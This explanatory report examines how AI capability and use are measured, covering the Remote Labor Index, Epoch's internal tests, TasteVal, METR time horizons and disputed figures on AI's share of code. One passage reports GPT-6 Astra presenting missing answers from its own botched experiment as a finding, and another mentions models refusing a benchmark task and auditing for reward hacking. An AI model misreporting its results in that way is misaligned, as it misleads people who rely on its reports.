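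Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with data OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. In his comparison, for the same models at 80% success, the METR-style horizon was 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. He also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

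His larger ratios deserve less weight. For September 1, he puts the longest METR-style horizon of any model at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes. But this ratio compares the best model anywhere with OpenAI's own use of AI.

Naam calculated all of his METR-style figures from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. METR did not measure them. The conversion could be off by a large factor, especially for models near or beyond the limit of METR's tasks. Some of the work that employees gave the models may also have been impossible, an objection Naam answers in an addendum. But only a very large error would close a 33-fold gap, and METR's own findings on messy tasks give reason to expect a gap in this direction.

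METR has answered part of the criticism by applying its method to other fields, where it found similar exponential growth from different starting levels. A critic replied in a comment at Transformer, a publication about AI, that these other tests share the same flaws: many of their human times are guesses, their tasks are also unrealistic, and AI companies train their models for all of them. If the tests' errors are related, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

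In some fields the method hardly works. When METR tried it on questions about videos, how long a question took people had little to do with whether the models succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similarly weak relationship across a broad range of tasks from ordinary jobs. The relationship is strong on METR's software tasks, so a horizon of one working week is informative about well-defined technical tasks, but it doesn't show that a model can do a week of work in accounting, teaching or law.

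## Whether finished work meets a professional's standard

METR's time horizons come mostly from tasks that a program can score. A client who pays for a logo or a floor plan instead compares the files with what she asked for and decides whether to accept them. An automatic check covers only requirements that somebody thought of in advance and could express in code. Much of what clients pay professionals for, such as a clear layout or a good choice of what to leave out, is hard to specify that way.

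In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built a test from real freelance projects and first tried to grade the work against a detailed list of criteria for each project. They found that work could meet the criteria and still fall short of a professional standard, particularly in design, so they instead asked human judges whether a reasonable client would accept the result.

### The Remote Labor Index

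The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI developed the Remote Labor Index. It has 240 projects in fields such as 3D modeling, architecture, graphic design, video, audio and data analysis. Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job and the finished work of the professional who did it.

To find projects, the researchers bought samples of past work from 358 freelancers on Upwork for $15 to $200 each. The freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform. The researchers collected 550 projects this way and kept fewer than half. The median project in the final set took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, although a few took more than 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

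The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It excludes jobs that require physical labor or contact with other people, and jobs whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also excludes back-end programming, because judges could not easily assess it in a web browser. Models are good at programming, so excluding back-end work probably lowers their scores, while excluding contact with clients may raise them. A score of 40% therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 40% of all freelance work.

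The judges are trained workers and subject experts. They study the brief, compare the AI's files with the professional's and give the AI's work one of three ratings:

1. It is clearly worse than the professional's work, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. A reasonable client would accept it, and it is better overall than the professional's work.

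The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work gets a 2 or a 3.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable judging than it seems, because nearly all the AI work failed. Two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would also agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 0.95). Agreement rates for newer models, whose work judges accept far more often, would be more informative.

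The automation rate also gives a $50 project the same weight as a $10,000 one. The paper therefore defines a second measure, "autoflation," which is the percentage a buyer would save on the whole set of projects by always choosing the cheapest acceptable option:

autoflation = 1 − (total of the cheapest acceptable prices) / (total of the professionals' prices)

Suppose an agent does a $200 project acceptably for $20 but fails at an $800 project. Its automation rate is 50%, but the buyer's total cost falls only 18%, from $1,000 to $820.

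### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The highest automation rate has risen quickly since the index came out:

| Date | Best result | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The mid-2026 result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which also gives 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The center's partner, Scale Labs, ran the human judging.

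The harness had improved too. The center ran each model in its developer's own coding harness, Claude Code or Codex, and added a tool for operating a computer. The agents had up to 24 hours per project and worked on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D work and Kdenlive for video. A second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files and comparing them with the brief. The first agent revised its work until the second was satisfied or the money ran out. The center found that this loop improved results, because agents tend to overrate their own work.

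Part of the rise from 4.2% to 15.8% may therefore be due to the harness. The difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is better evidence of progress in the models themselves, since both worked in the same harness. But Fable 5, which costs more per token, had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two. A professional's work on the median project cost only a third more than that $150, so an agent that used its whole budget would have saved the client little on many projects.

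Anthropic published the 41.3% result, measured at high effort, when it released Fable 5.2 on November 9. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21% in the same comparison. The margin of error for 41.3% on 240 projects is about six percentage points, so chance cannot explain the 20-point lead. The comparison with Fable 5's 15.8% is less exact, because a developer may use a different harness or budget from the center's. Fable 5.2 has the best result so far, but it failed to match the professional on nearly six projects out of ten.

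### What clients would reject

The center's examples show how work can look good and still be unacceptable. One client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of her engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' rings, but on closer inspection the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded. Another client wanted a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures. The center published three Fable 5 samples and says no client would have accepted any of them as finished work, although all three were better than older models' work.

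Success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional needed for a project increased, so the center concluded that it could not calculate a meaningful time horizon. Models finished some digital art and programming projects that would have taken a person hours, but failed at transcribing music and testing a real-time game, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

The center also tried to replace the human judges with an AI agent that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the work. The researchers adjusted its threshold until its overall acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%. They then used it on two newer models:

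| Model | Accepted by human judges | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models almost correctly but made the newer ones look two to three times as successful as they were. According to the center, this is because judging a project takes many of the same skills as doing it. For example, to discover that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture was a fake, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect the shapes. An AI judge that operates such programs badly will see only the attractive picture. Newer models also produce more work that looks finished at first sight, which may be why a threshold that suited the older models was too lenient for the newer ones.

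### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Employers judge work by a different standard from freelance clients, because colleagues have to build on it. Epoch AI tested models on jobs that its own staff do regularly, including graphic design, data analysis, planning research projects and drafting short articles. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the latest round, none of six models met the standard for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

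Epoch had published an earlier round in October, with six models and 11 tasks, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) summed up the verdict on whether AI could do the organization's work as "not yet." Epoch graded each task against a list of what it would expect from a human employee, and a score of 100% means it would be willing to hand the task over to the AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

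Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected all of this work, or sent it back for revision, if a person had submitted it. The 65% therefore doesn't mean that the models are two thirds of the way to automation. The remaining items may also be the hardest. For instance, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments.

In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. A researcher would be expected to notice the mistake and repeat the runs with a higher limit. Astra instead presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do, so the report's main conclusion was wrong. The error would have been hard to catch with an automatic check because the experiment had run and the report was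 complete.

In a graphic design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart so crowded with information that its main point was hard to see. Epoch's designer made a clean, simple chart for the same task. In general, the models did better on clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than on work that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples.

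A reader commenting on the article noticed a similar pattern in the first Remote Labor Index results. By the reader's account, 45.6% of failures were work below a professional standard, and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed files. The newer examples from both tests suggest that quality is now the larger problem.

The test covered only 11 tasks at one research organization, so other employers could get quite different results. Epoch's staff also set the standard for their own jobs and may be stricter than an outside client would be. But Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

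People who use the models without a fixed brief are often more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Fable 5.2 to create the most impressive thing he could share with his readers. It made a video in one attempt, which he judged to be at about the level of a human expert. The model could choose a subject and style that suited its strengths, but a client may ask for something it does badly. Mollick also found that Fable 5.2 was still well behind people in some areas, and says these gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors and hallucinations.

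### Agents' Last Exam

Judging finished work takes a lot of expert time, so some researchers look for professional tasks whose results a program can check. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) is the largest recent attempt. Its developers worked with more than 250 industry experts to collect over 1,000 tasks from 55 fields, based on the US government's list of occupations, and they add tasks as more industries take part. When the benchmark came out in June, agents fully passed an average of fewer than 1% of the tasks in its hardest tier across common models and harnesses.

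Each task has its own checker, which gives a score between 0 and 1. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can control how long they work, explains that only a score of 1 counts as a full pass. A reported result can therefore be a partial score or a rate of full passes, as on OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on this benchmark, but on the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 did about twice as well as the previous Astra.

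Models may rank differently on the two tests partly because Agents' Last Exam includes only tasks whose results a program can check. A model that follows exact requirements closely could do well on it and still produce drawings or videos that a client would reject.

### Judging what is worth doing

Epoch's examples involve judgment, which people use to decide what matters when they can't settle a question by rule or measurement. Kinniment and colleagues at METR included judgment tasks in their November 2026 update because judgment is an important part of AI research. A company that wanted AI to take over its research would need models that can decide which questions to study as well as write code for experiments.

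In one of METR's tasks, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of them useful. METR itself is more favorable to the newest models, describing the performance of models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" and that of models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar."

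These statements are compatible if a design can meet METR's standard without being one METR would want to use. METR's wording is more informative because it separates weak designs from nearly adequate ones. A reader told only that none of the designs was useful would not learn that they had improved over a year.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had used similar material in September, when it tested Opus 5.5 before its release. One of the five tasks came from a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had rated (METR, 2026). A model can't run an experiment to check whether it has rated such an argument correctly. It has to recognize a hidden assumption or a step that doesn't follow, and judge how much this weakens the argument.

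METR had also seen a gap between technical skill and judgment in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5, a model from the same company. On 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of its predecessor and solved some that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information (METR, 2026). METR concluded that the model probably could not reliably complete research projects of several weeks by itself.

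Progress in judgment is hard to measure because people have to score the results and may disagree. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz, one of the researchers on METR's update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

In October 2026, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with human experts at "research taste," which the paper defines as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The test provides the problem, so it measures only the last two. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt, which seems at first to contradict METR's results.

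The benchmark has eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model or making a model resist harmful prompts. To separate the choice of experiments from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn divide the work between two agents:

1. The Researcher, which is the model or person under test, describes an experiment in general terms.
2. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the results.
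3. The Researcher studies the results and describes the next experiment.
4. The loop continues until the experiments have used 40 hours of computing time or 120 hours have passed in total.

After every submission, the Researcher receives its score on one set of data. The final score comes from a second set, which the Researcher never sees, so it can't succeed just by fitting the first set closely.

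The 24 experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the human standard.

They measure efficiency with a compute multiplier:

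compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach it

The multiplier is the expert's time divided by the model's time to reach the same score, which is the lower of their two final scores. If the expert takes all 40 hours to reach a final score that the model reaches after 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times on each task and took the geometric mean of the multipliers. A model with a multiplier of 2.3 would need about 17 hours to get as far as the expert did in 40.

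The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.15 to 4.37, so it was probably better than the best expert attempt, but by an uncertain amount. In a comparison on seven tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68, with an interval of 0.76 to 3.81, which includes the experts' level. Both models refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changed their results. An AI auditor flagged no reward hacking in the final submissions of the leading current models.

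The human standard is demanding because it is the best expert attempt. But each task had only a few experts, so a different group could have set a higher or lower standard. On average, Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts.

The leading models' efficiency has improved much faster than the quality of their final results. Their compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts, regardless of how much computing time they used, have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Comparing a model directly with the experts cannot show how far it exceeds their best score. To reduce this problem, Jaffe and Sherburn measured the newest models against an earlier one, Claude Opus 5, and converted the results into multiples of the experts' efficiency.

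### Why feedback may explain the difference

Opus 5.5 chose better experiments than the experts did on TasteVal, but its evaluation designs were only borderline at METR. A likely explanation is that TasteVal gives fast, clear feedback. If the Researcher has a bad idea, the next score usually shows it within hours, and the Researcher can try another. Somebody who designs an evaluation may find out only months later, after other people have used it, whether it measured anything useful. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they chose tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results, and that their benchmark may therefore overstate progress.

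Feedback can help a model correct its mistakes during a task, and it also determines which abilities developers can improve during training. A good choice of research topic is much harder to reward than correct code, because nobody may know for years whether the choice was good. Models could therefore have weaker judgment in open-ended work even if they got feedback while working.

GPT-6 Astra's failed pilot experiment at Epoch fits this explanation. Interpreting an experiment is one of the skills TasteVal measures, but in the pilot Astra had no score to show that its conclusion was wrong. On TasteVal, a similar misunderstanding would probably have led to a poor next experiment and a low score. The critic in the Remote Labor Index harness also provides feedback, and it improved the agents' work. But an AI critic can miss the same faults as the agent it corrects.

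The tests differ in other ways too. TasteVal gives every Researcher a fixed problem and a definition of success, whereas someone designing an evaluation has to decide what is worth measuring. METR's researchers scored designs against their own standard, while Jaffe and Sherburn compared models with a few people working under the same limits. Repeating TasteVal with the scores hidden until the end could isolate the effect of feedback. If the models then lost more of their efficiency than the experts did, feedback would be a large part of the explanation.

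## What share of code AI writes, and what is being counted

Unlike the results of tests such as TasteVal and the Remote Labor Index, the AI code share is a measure of use. It is a fraction:

AI code share = code that somebody attributes to AI / all the code counted

The figures that companies and researchers published in 2026 for AI's share of code range from about 27% to over 90%. They vary partly because some programmers use AI far more than others, and partly because they measure different things. A share of 50% at one company may therefore reflect less use of AI than a share of 30% at another.

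### How the counting changes the share

Anyone who calculates an AI code share has to make several choices:

- The unit can be characters, lines, functions or commits. A function is a self-contained block of code that does one job. A commit is a set of changes that a programmer saves together, and it can contain one line or thousands.
- The count can take place at different stages. A model suggests code, a programmer accepts some of it, the team merges some of that into the main version of the project, and part of it is still there a year later.
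- AI can generate code or merely assist with it. An agent may write a whole feature from a short request, or a model may finish a line that a programmer began.
- The count can cover only new code or everything in the project, including code from before AI tools existed.
- The programmers can be one company's staff, the users of one tool or everyone.

Suppose a small team builds a booking website and merges 10,000 lines of code in a month. An agent writes 5,000 lines of automated tests, which the team merges in two commits. The programmers write a payment system of 2,000 lines in ten commits and accept an AI tool's suggestions for half of those lines. They write the other 3,000 lines by hand, in eight commits. A month later they notice that many of the tests check the same thing, and they delete 3,000 lines of them.

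| What the team counts | Calculation | AI code share |
|---|---|---|
| Commits by the agent | 2 of 20 | 10% |
| AI-generated lines that survive the next month | 3,000 of 7,000 | 43% |
| Merged lines that the agent wrote | 5,000 of 10,000 | 50% |
| Merged lines from the agent or from accepted suggestions | 6,000 of 10,000 | 60% |
| Merged lines in parts that AI wrote or assisted with | 7,000 of 10,000 | 70% |

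The team could truthfully publish any of these numbers. If it was adding to a website that already had 90,000 handwritten lines, it could also say AI had written 6% of the site's code.

Toolmakers often also publish an acceptance rate, the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown, which is easy to confuse with a share of code. GitHub's *Research* (2022) describes several measures of the use of its assistant Copilot, including the number of characters it contributed and the number of suggestions that programmers kept. The acceptance rate was the measure most closely connected with how productive users felt. At Google in 2024, programmers accepted 37% of the AI's suggestions, and those suggestions supplied 50% of the characters. A programmer who rejects most suggestions can still get half of her code from AI if the tool makes enough of them.

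### The claim that AI writes 41% of all code

One widely repeated statistic is that AI writes 41% of all code. Lenz, a website where AI systems debate and check claims, quotes several versions. A page from the company Mocha applies the number to all code written globally and attributes it to a 2025 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. A page from EliteBrains combines it with a total of 256 billion AI-generated lines. A forum post gives 41% as the figure for 2026.

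The number's exact origin is uncertain, but it closely resembles two figures from early 2023, both of which cover only Copilot users. In February, GitHub (2023) announced an average of 46%, with 61% for those programming in Java. In March, GitHub's owner, Microsoft, said that about 40% of the code Copilot users checked in was "AI-generated and unmodified," according to a passage Lenz quotes. Microsoft's number may be lower because it leaves out suggestions that programmers accepted and then changed.

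The error lies in applying a share among Copilot users to everybody. If nobody else uses AI, then:

AI's share of all code = AI's share of the users' code × the users' share of all code

If Copilot users wrote a tenth of the world's code in 2023, and Copilot wrote 46% of theirs, then it wrote 4.6% of the total. For Copilot alone to write 41% of all code, its users would have had to produce 89% of it (0.41 / 0.46). GitHub's announcement mentions just over a million users. Some other programmers were already using AI in early 2023, for instance by copying code from ChatGPT, but they would have had to do so on an enormous scale to make up the difference.

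The qualification can disappear gradually. According to a page on software statistics that Lenz quotes, AI assistants generate 46% of the code written by developers "on the platform." Readers will probably assume this means GitHub, which many people use without Copilot. If the next writer leaves out "on the platform," the figure becomes a claim about all code.

GitHub's own wording made this mistake easier. The text of its 2023 announcement gives 46% as an average, but the description of a graphic on the same page says "up to 46% of all code." That makes the average a maximum and doesn't mention Copilot's users. The announcement also says Copilot was generating 27% of "developers' code" in June 2022. ITPro's *GitHub makes Copilot generally available despite weak effectiveness*, which covered the original claim, reports it as an average of 27% of users' code files, with 40% for Python.

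Axios corrected the text and headline of *GitHub sees uptick in coders using AI assistant* (2021) because Copilot was suggesting 30% of new code only in some programming languages.

### Google's changing figures

Companies can count AI-written code more directly than outsiders can, because they have records of what their programmers type, accept and merge. Google once published its exact method. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, defined the share as:

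accepted AI characters / (accepted AI characters + manually typed characters)

By this definition, which excludes pasted code, AI completed 50% of the characters in June 2024. Four months later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code. *Fortune* reported the figure under the headline *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI* (McKenna, 2024), which left out the word "new."

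Pichai's figure was probably lower because it had a broader denominator, since Google's programmers are unlikely to have halved their use of AI between June and October. If a programmer types 400 characters, accepts 400 from the AI and pastes 800 from elsewhere in the project, the June formula gives 50%, but AI generated only 25% of the characters she added.

Google's later statements have changed in wording as well as in size:

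| Date | Google's or Alphabet's figure | Description of the code |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 50% | Characters typed or accepted in the code editor |
| October 2024 | Over 25% | New code |
| October 2025 | "Nearly half" | "All code" |
| February 2026 | About 50% | "Our code," written by "coding agents" |
| April 2026 | 75% | "All new code," "AI-generated and approved by engineers" |

Anat Ashkenazi, the finance chief of Google's parent company, Alphabet, gave both the October 2025 and February 2026 figures. The first is in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), and Computer Weekly reports the second, along with her remark that Google's own engineers review the agents' work. The 75% comes from Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026), which says the share was 50% "last fall." That matches Ashkenazi's "nearly half," so Google probably counted in a similar way both times.

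Google has not given the 75% a definition like the one from 2024. The announcement gives no unit, and it is unclear whether the figure includes single lines completed by a model as well as whole features written by agents, or how Google counts a function that an agent wrote and an engineer then largely rewrote. "Approved by engineers" means that an engineer agreed to use the code, but the engineer may have studied every line or made only a quick check.

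The share also depends on the kind of work. In the same announcement, Google describes a complicated code migration that agents and engineers completed together. Migrations move software to a new system or format and can involve repetitive changes to huge numbers of lines. A few such projects could considerably raise the share of a company's code written by AI, even if its engineers still wrote most of the code for new products.

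A rise in the AI-written share from 50% to 75% also doesn't show whether people wrote less code. If people wrote as much as before, the amount of AI-written code tripled, from one line per human-written line to three, and the total doubled. If the total stayed the same, people wrote half as much as before.

Google has a commercial interest in a high figure. Its announcement advertises Google Cloud, which sells AI models and agents to other companies, and presents Google as the first customer for its own technology. Ashkenazi gave her figure in October when an analyst asked where Alphabet could find savings to offset its rising spending. This is no reason to think the figures are false, but if several figures are correct, Google has a reason to pick an impressive one.

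### Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta

Anthropic has published the highest figures. It first said that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's code, then reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. If the shares were exactly 80% and 90%, the share written by people halved, from 20% to 10%, though the rise in Claude's share looks smaller than the rise at Google.

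Companies can face legal action over misleading statements in securities filings, so Anthropic had good reason to be careful with the number. But "code contributions" could mean lines, commits or some other unit. It is also unclear how Anthropic counts code that an engineer planned in detail and Claude typed out. Anthropic sells Claude as a programming tool, so a high share is good advertising to customers and investors. Its staff also have unusual access to the model and experience with it, so other companies probably won't reach the same share just by buying it.

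Microsoft's best-known figure comes from chief executive Satya Nadella, who said in April 2025 that AI had written 20% to 30% of the code in some projects, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. The company-wide share could have been much lower if the other projects used little AI. Around the same time, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, said he believed AI would generate 95% of code within five years, which is a forecast rather than a measured share.

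TechSpot also reports that Meta set a 2026 target for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. If all engineers committed the same amount and the other 35% used no AI, meeting the target would mean using AI for at least about 49% of the code (0.65 × 0.75). Code that an engineer wrote with some help from AI may also count toward the target.

A target can also distort the measure. An engineer who needs to reach 75% may ask an agent to make a one-line change that she could have typed faster herself, which raises the share of code written by AI without benefiting the company.

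### Detecting AI-written code in public projects

Outside researchers usually have no record of whether a person or an AI wrote a piece of code. For *Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to distinguish AI-written Python functions from human-written ones. They applied it to more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers on GitHub and estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States at the end of 2024.

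The researchers trained the classifier as follows:

1. They collected functions that people had written. Many dated from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. Others came from later collections of programming problems, so that the classifier would also learn from more recent human styles.
2. A language model described each function in English, including what went into it and what came out.
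3. A second language model received only the description and wrote a new function from it.
4. The researchers trained a neural network to tell the two versions apart, using an existing model called GraphCodeBERT that represents both the text of a function and the way data moves through it.

Because the two versions do the same job, the classifier has to rely on differences in how people and models write. If the researchers had compared human-written games with AI-written accounting software, the classifier might have learned to tell games from accounting software instead. An earlier version of the study, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), gives the number of human-written functions as 4,000 and lists the models as GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini.

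The classifier had a ROC AUC of 0.96 on examples it had not trained on. This means that, given one AI-written function and one human-written function chosen at random, it will rate the AI-written one as more likely to be AI's work about 96% of the time.

Daniotti and colleagues then gathered the public Python work of 100,097 developers in the United States and 60,000 in five other countries, where they drew a new sample of 2,000 developers per country for each year from 2019 to 2024. The commits contained about 5 million functions that the researchers could classify. In the 2025 version, they kept a function only if the commit had changed more than 80% of its lines. The estimate therefore covers new and heavily rewritten functions and largely leaves out small repairs to old code.

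Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, a press release from the institute that led the study, gives these shares:

| Country | Estimated share of Python functions written by AI |
|---|---|
| United States | 29% |
| France | 24% |
| Germany | 23% |
| India | 20% |
| Russia | 15% |
| China | 12% |

The US share had been about 5% in 2022. It rose sharply after the launches of Copilot, ChatGPT and models of GPT-4's generation. US developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for those who had been on it longest. The researchers found no difference in AI use between men and women, whose gender they inferred from first names.

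### What date and what code the 29% refers to

Accounts of the study give different dates for the 29% figure. The press release gives early 2025 in its introduction and the end of 2024 in its summary. A news article that Lenz quotes gives the end of 2025. The abstract of the *Science* article, published in January 2026, says that AI "currently" writes 29% of the functions, but the data end in December 2024. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Frank Neffke, who specifies the last quarter of 2024.

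The difference matters because coding agents improved greatly during 2025. The 29% figure, two years old by December 2026, dates from a time when many programmers were still completing lines with Copilot or copying functions from a chat window.

The press release's headline also describes the code too broadly, as "new software code." The study covers Python functions in public projects on GitHub. Daniotti and colleagues cite an estimate that Python makes up about 17% of the code there. Companies keep most commercial software private, and their programmers may have stricter rules about AI or better tools than volunteers do.

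The researchers argue that the result may apply more widely because it is close to the shares that Microsoft and Amazon have claimed. This is weak support, because Nadella's 20% to 30% covered only some of Microsoft's projects and he gave no unit, so the numbers could agree by chance. In 2024, Google alone gave figures of both 50% and just over 25%.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

A classifier sometimes takes human code for AI's and misses some code that AI wrote. The share of functions it flags is therefore not the share that AI wrote. Let d be the share it flags, t the share of AI-written functions it correctly flags and f the share of human-written functions it flags by mistake. If AI wrote a share y of all functions, then:

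d = t × y + f × (1 − y)

Solving for y gives the correction that Daniotti and colleagues used:

y = (d − f) / (t − f)

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the classifier flags 90% of AI-written functions and 8% of human-written ones. If it flags 32% of all new functions, the corrected share is:

(0.32 − 0.08) / (0.90 − 0.08) ≈ 0.29

Without the correction, the researchers would have reported 32%. The error would be far worse at low shares, because the classifier would flag 8% of functions even in a year when nobody used AI. The formula correctly turns that 8% into zero. The researchers' 2025 version put the US share for 2020 at 0%, which suggests that the correction worked well on code from that time.

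But the correction assumes that the classifier makes mistakes as often on real projects as on the test examples. Suppose that by 2024 people had picked up some of AI's habits, such as tidy explanatory comments, and the classifier wrongly flagged 12% of their functions instead of 8%. If it still flagged 32% overall, the true share would be about 26%, three points lower than the estimate. In a country where it flagged 18%, the estimate would be 12% but the true share only about 8%. The same change in human style would therefore cause a much larger relative error in the figure for China than in the one for the United States.

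The 29% could also be too low if the classifier missed more AI-written functions in real projects than in the original test. Daniotti and colleagues found that it still recognized code from newer models and from people's real conversations with chatbots, but somewhat less accurately. Their dataset, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), includes tests on Claude Sonnet 4, o3, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. AI-written code that a programmer later edited is probably the hardest to recognize, and it is also hard to say who should get credit for it.

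### What developers say about their own code

Surveys cover private code and any programming language, but they rely on developers' own estimates, and few developers track how many of their lines came from an AI. Some may also underreport their AI use because they worry that colleagues will think less of them, while employees of a company with a usage target have a reason to overreport it.

DX, a company that studies developer productivity, asks developers at more than 500 organizations how much of their merged code AI wrote. *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (Reock, 2026) reports that the average rose from 22% in the last quarter of 2025 to 27.4% in the first quarter of 2026. Among daily AI users, it rose from 24.1% to 30.8%.

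Reock, DX's deputy technology chief, had expected a larger increase because much better coding models came out in November and December. He suggests that most teams had not yet changed how they worked. The larger rise among daily users fits this explanation, since they had more opportunity to adapt.

Reock explains that DX gets its results by asking developers what they believe, but other accounts often present those results as measurements of the code itself. One article that Lenz quotes says AI-authored code "makes up 26.9% of all production code," based on data from about 4.2 million developers. Reock says DX plans to compare developers' answers with a new measure taken automatically from the systems that store the code.

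DX's figure also differs from a true share of code because it averages developers' percentages, so everyone's answer counts equally, however much code they merge. Suppose one developer merges 9,000 lines, 80% of them from AI, and another merges 1,000 lines, 10% of them from AI. The average of their answers is 45%, but AI wrote 73% of the lines. If heavy users of AI also produce more code, this method will underestimate AI's share of the total.

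Sonar, which sells software for checking code, published a survey in late 2025 in which developers said that 42% of their code was AI-generated or assisted. This category is much broader than DX's. A developer who wrote a function herself and asked a chatbot to find one mistake in it could count the whole function, so a headline describing the 42% as "written by AI" would be misleading.

### The JetBrains survey of 2026

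JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) separates the two categories. Between May and July 2026, the company asked over 15,000 professional developers about the code they had produced for work in the previous month. They reported the following averages:

| How the developers produced the code | Average share |
|---|---|
| AI agents generated it fully | about 47% |
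| The developer wrote it with some AI assistance | about 38% |
| The developer wrote it without AI | about 27% |

These shares add up to 112%, mainly because developers chose from ranges such as 1%–20% and 81%–99%, and JetBrains used each range's midpoint. Suppose agents write 85% of a developer's code, and she writes 10% with some help and 5% alone. She selects 81%–99% for the first question and 1%–20% for the other two. JetBrains records 90%, 10.5% and 10.5%, which add up to 111%. Some developers also gave inconsistent answers, and JetBrains removed only the most unrealistic ones.

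A rough correction is to divide each average by 112%. Agents would then account for 42% of the code, assisted work for 34% and unassisted work for 24%. The same answers would therefore put AI's share at 76% if assisted work is included, or 42% if only the agents' work is counted.

The averages also conceal large differences between developers. JetBrains sorted them into three groups with similar habits:

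| Group | Share of developers | Generated by agents | Written with AI assistance | Written without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic coders | 31% | 84% | 15% | 6% |
| AI-assisted coders | 47% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Manual coders | 23% | 10% | 25% | 75% |

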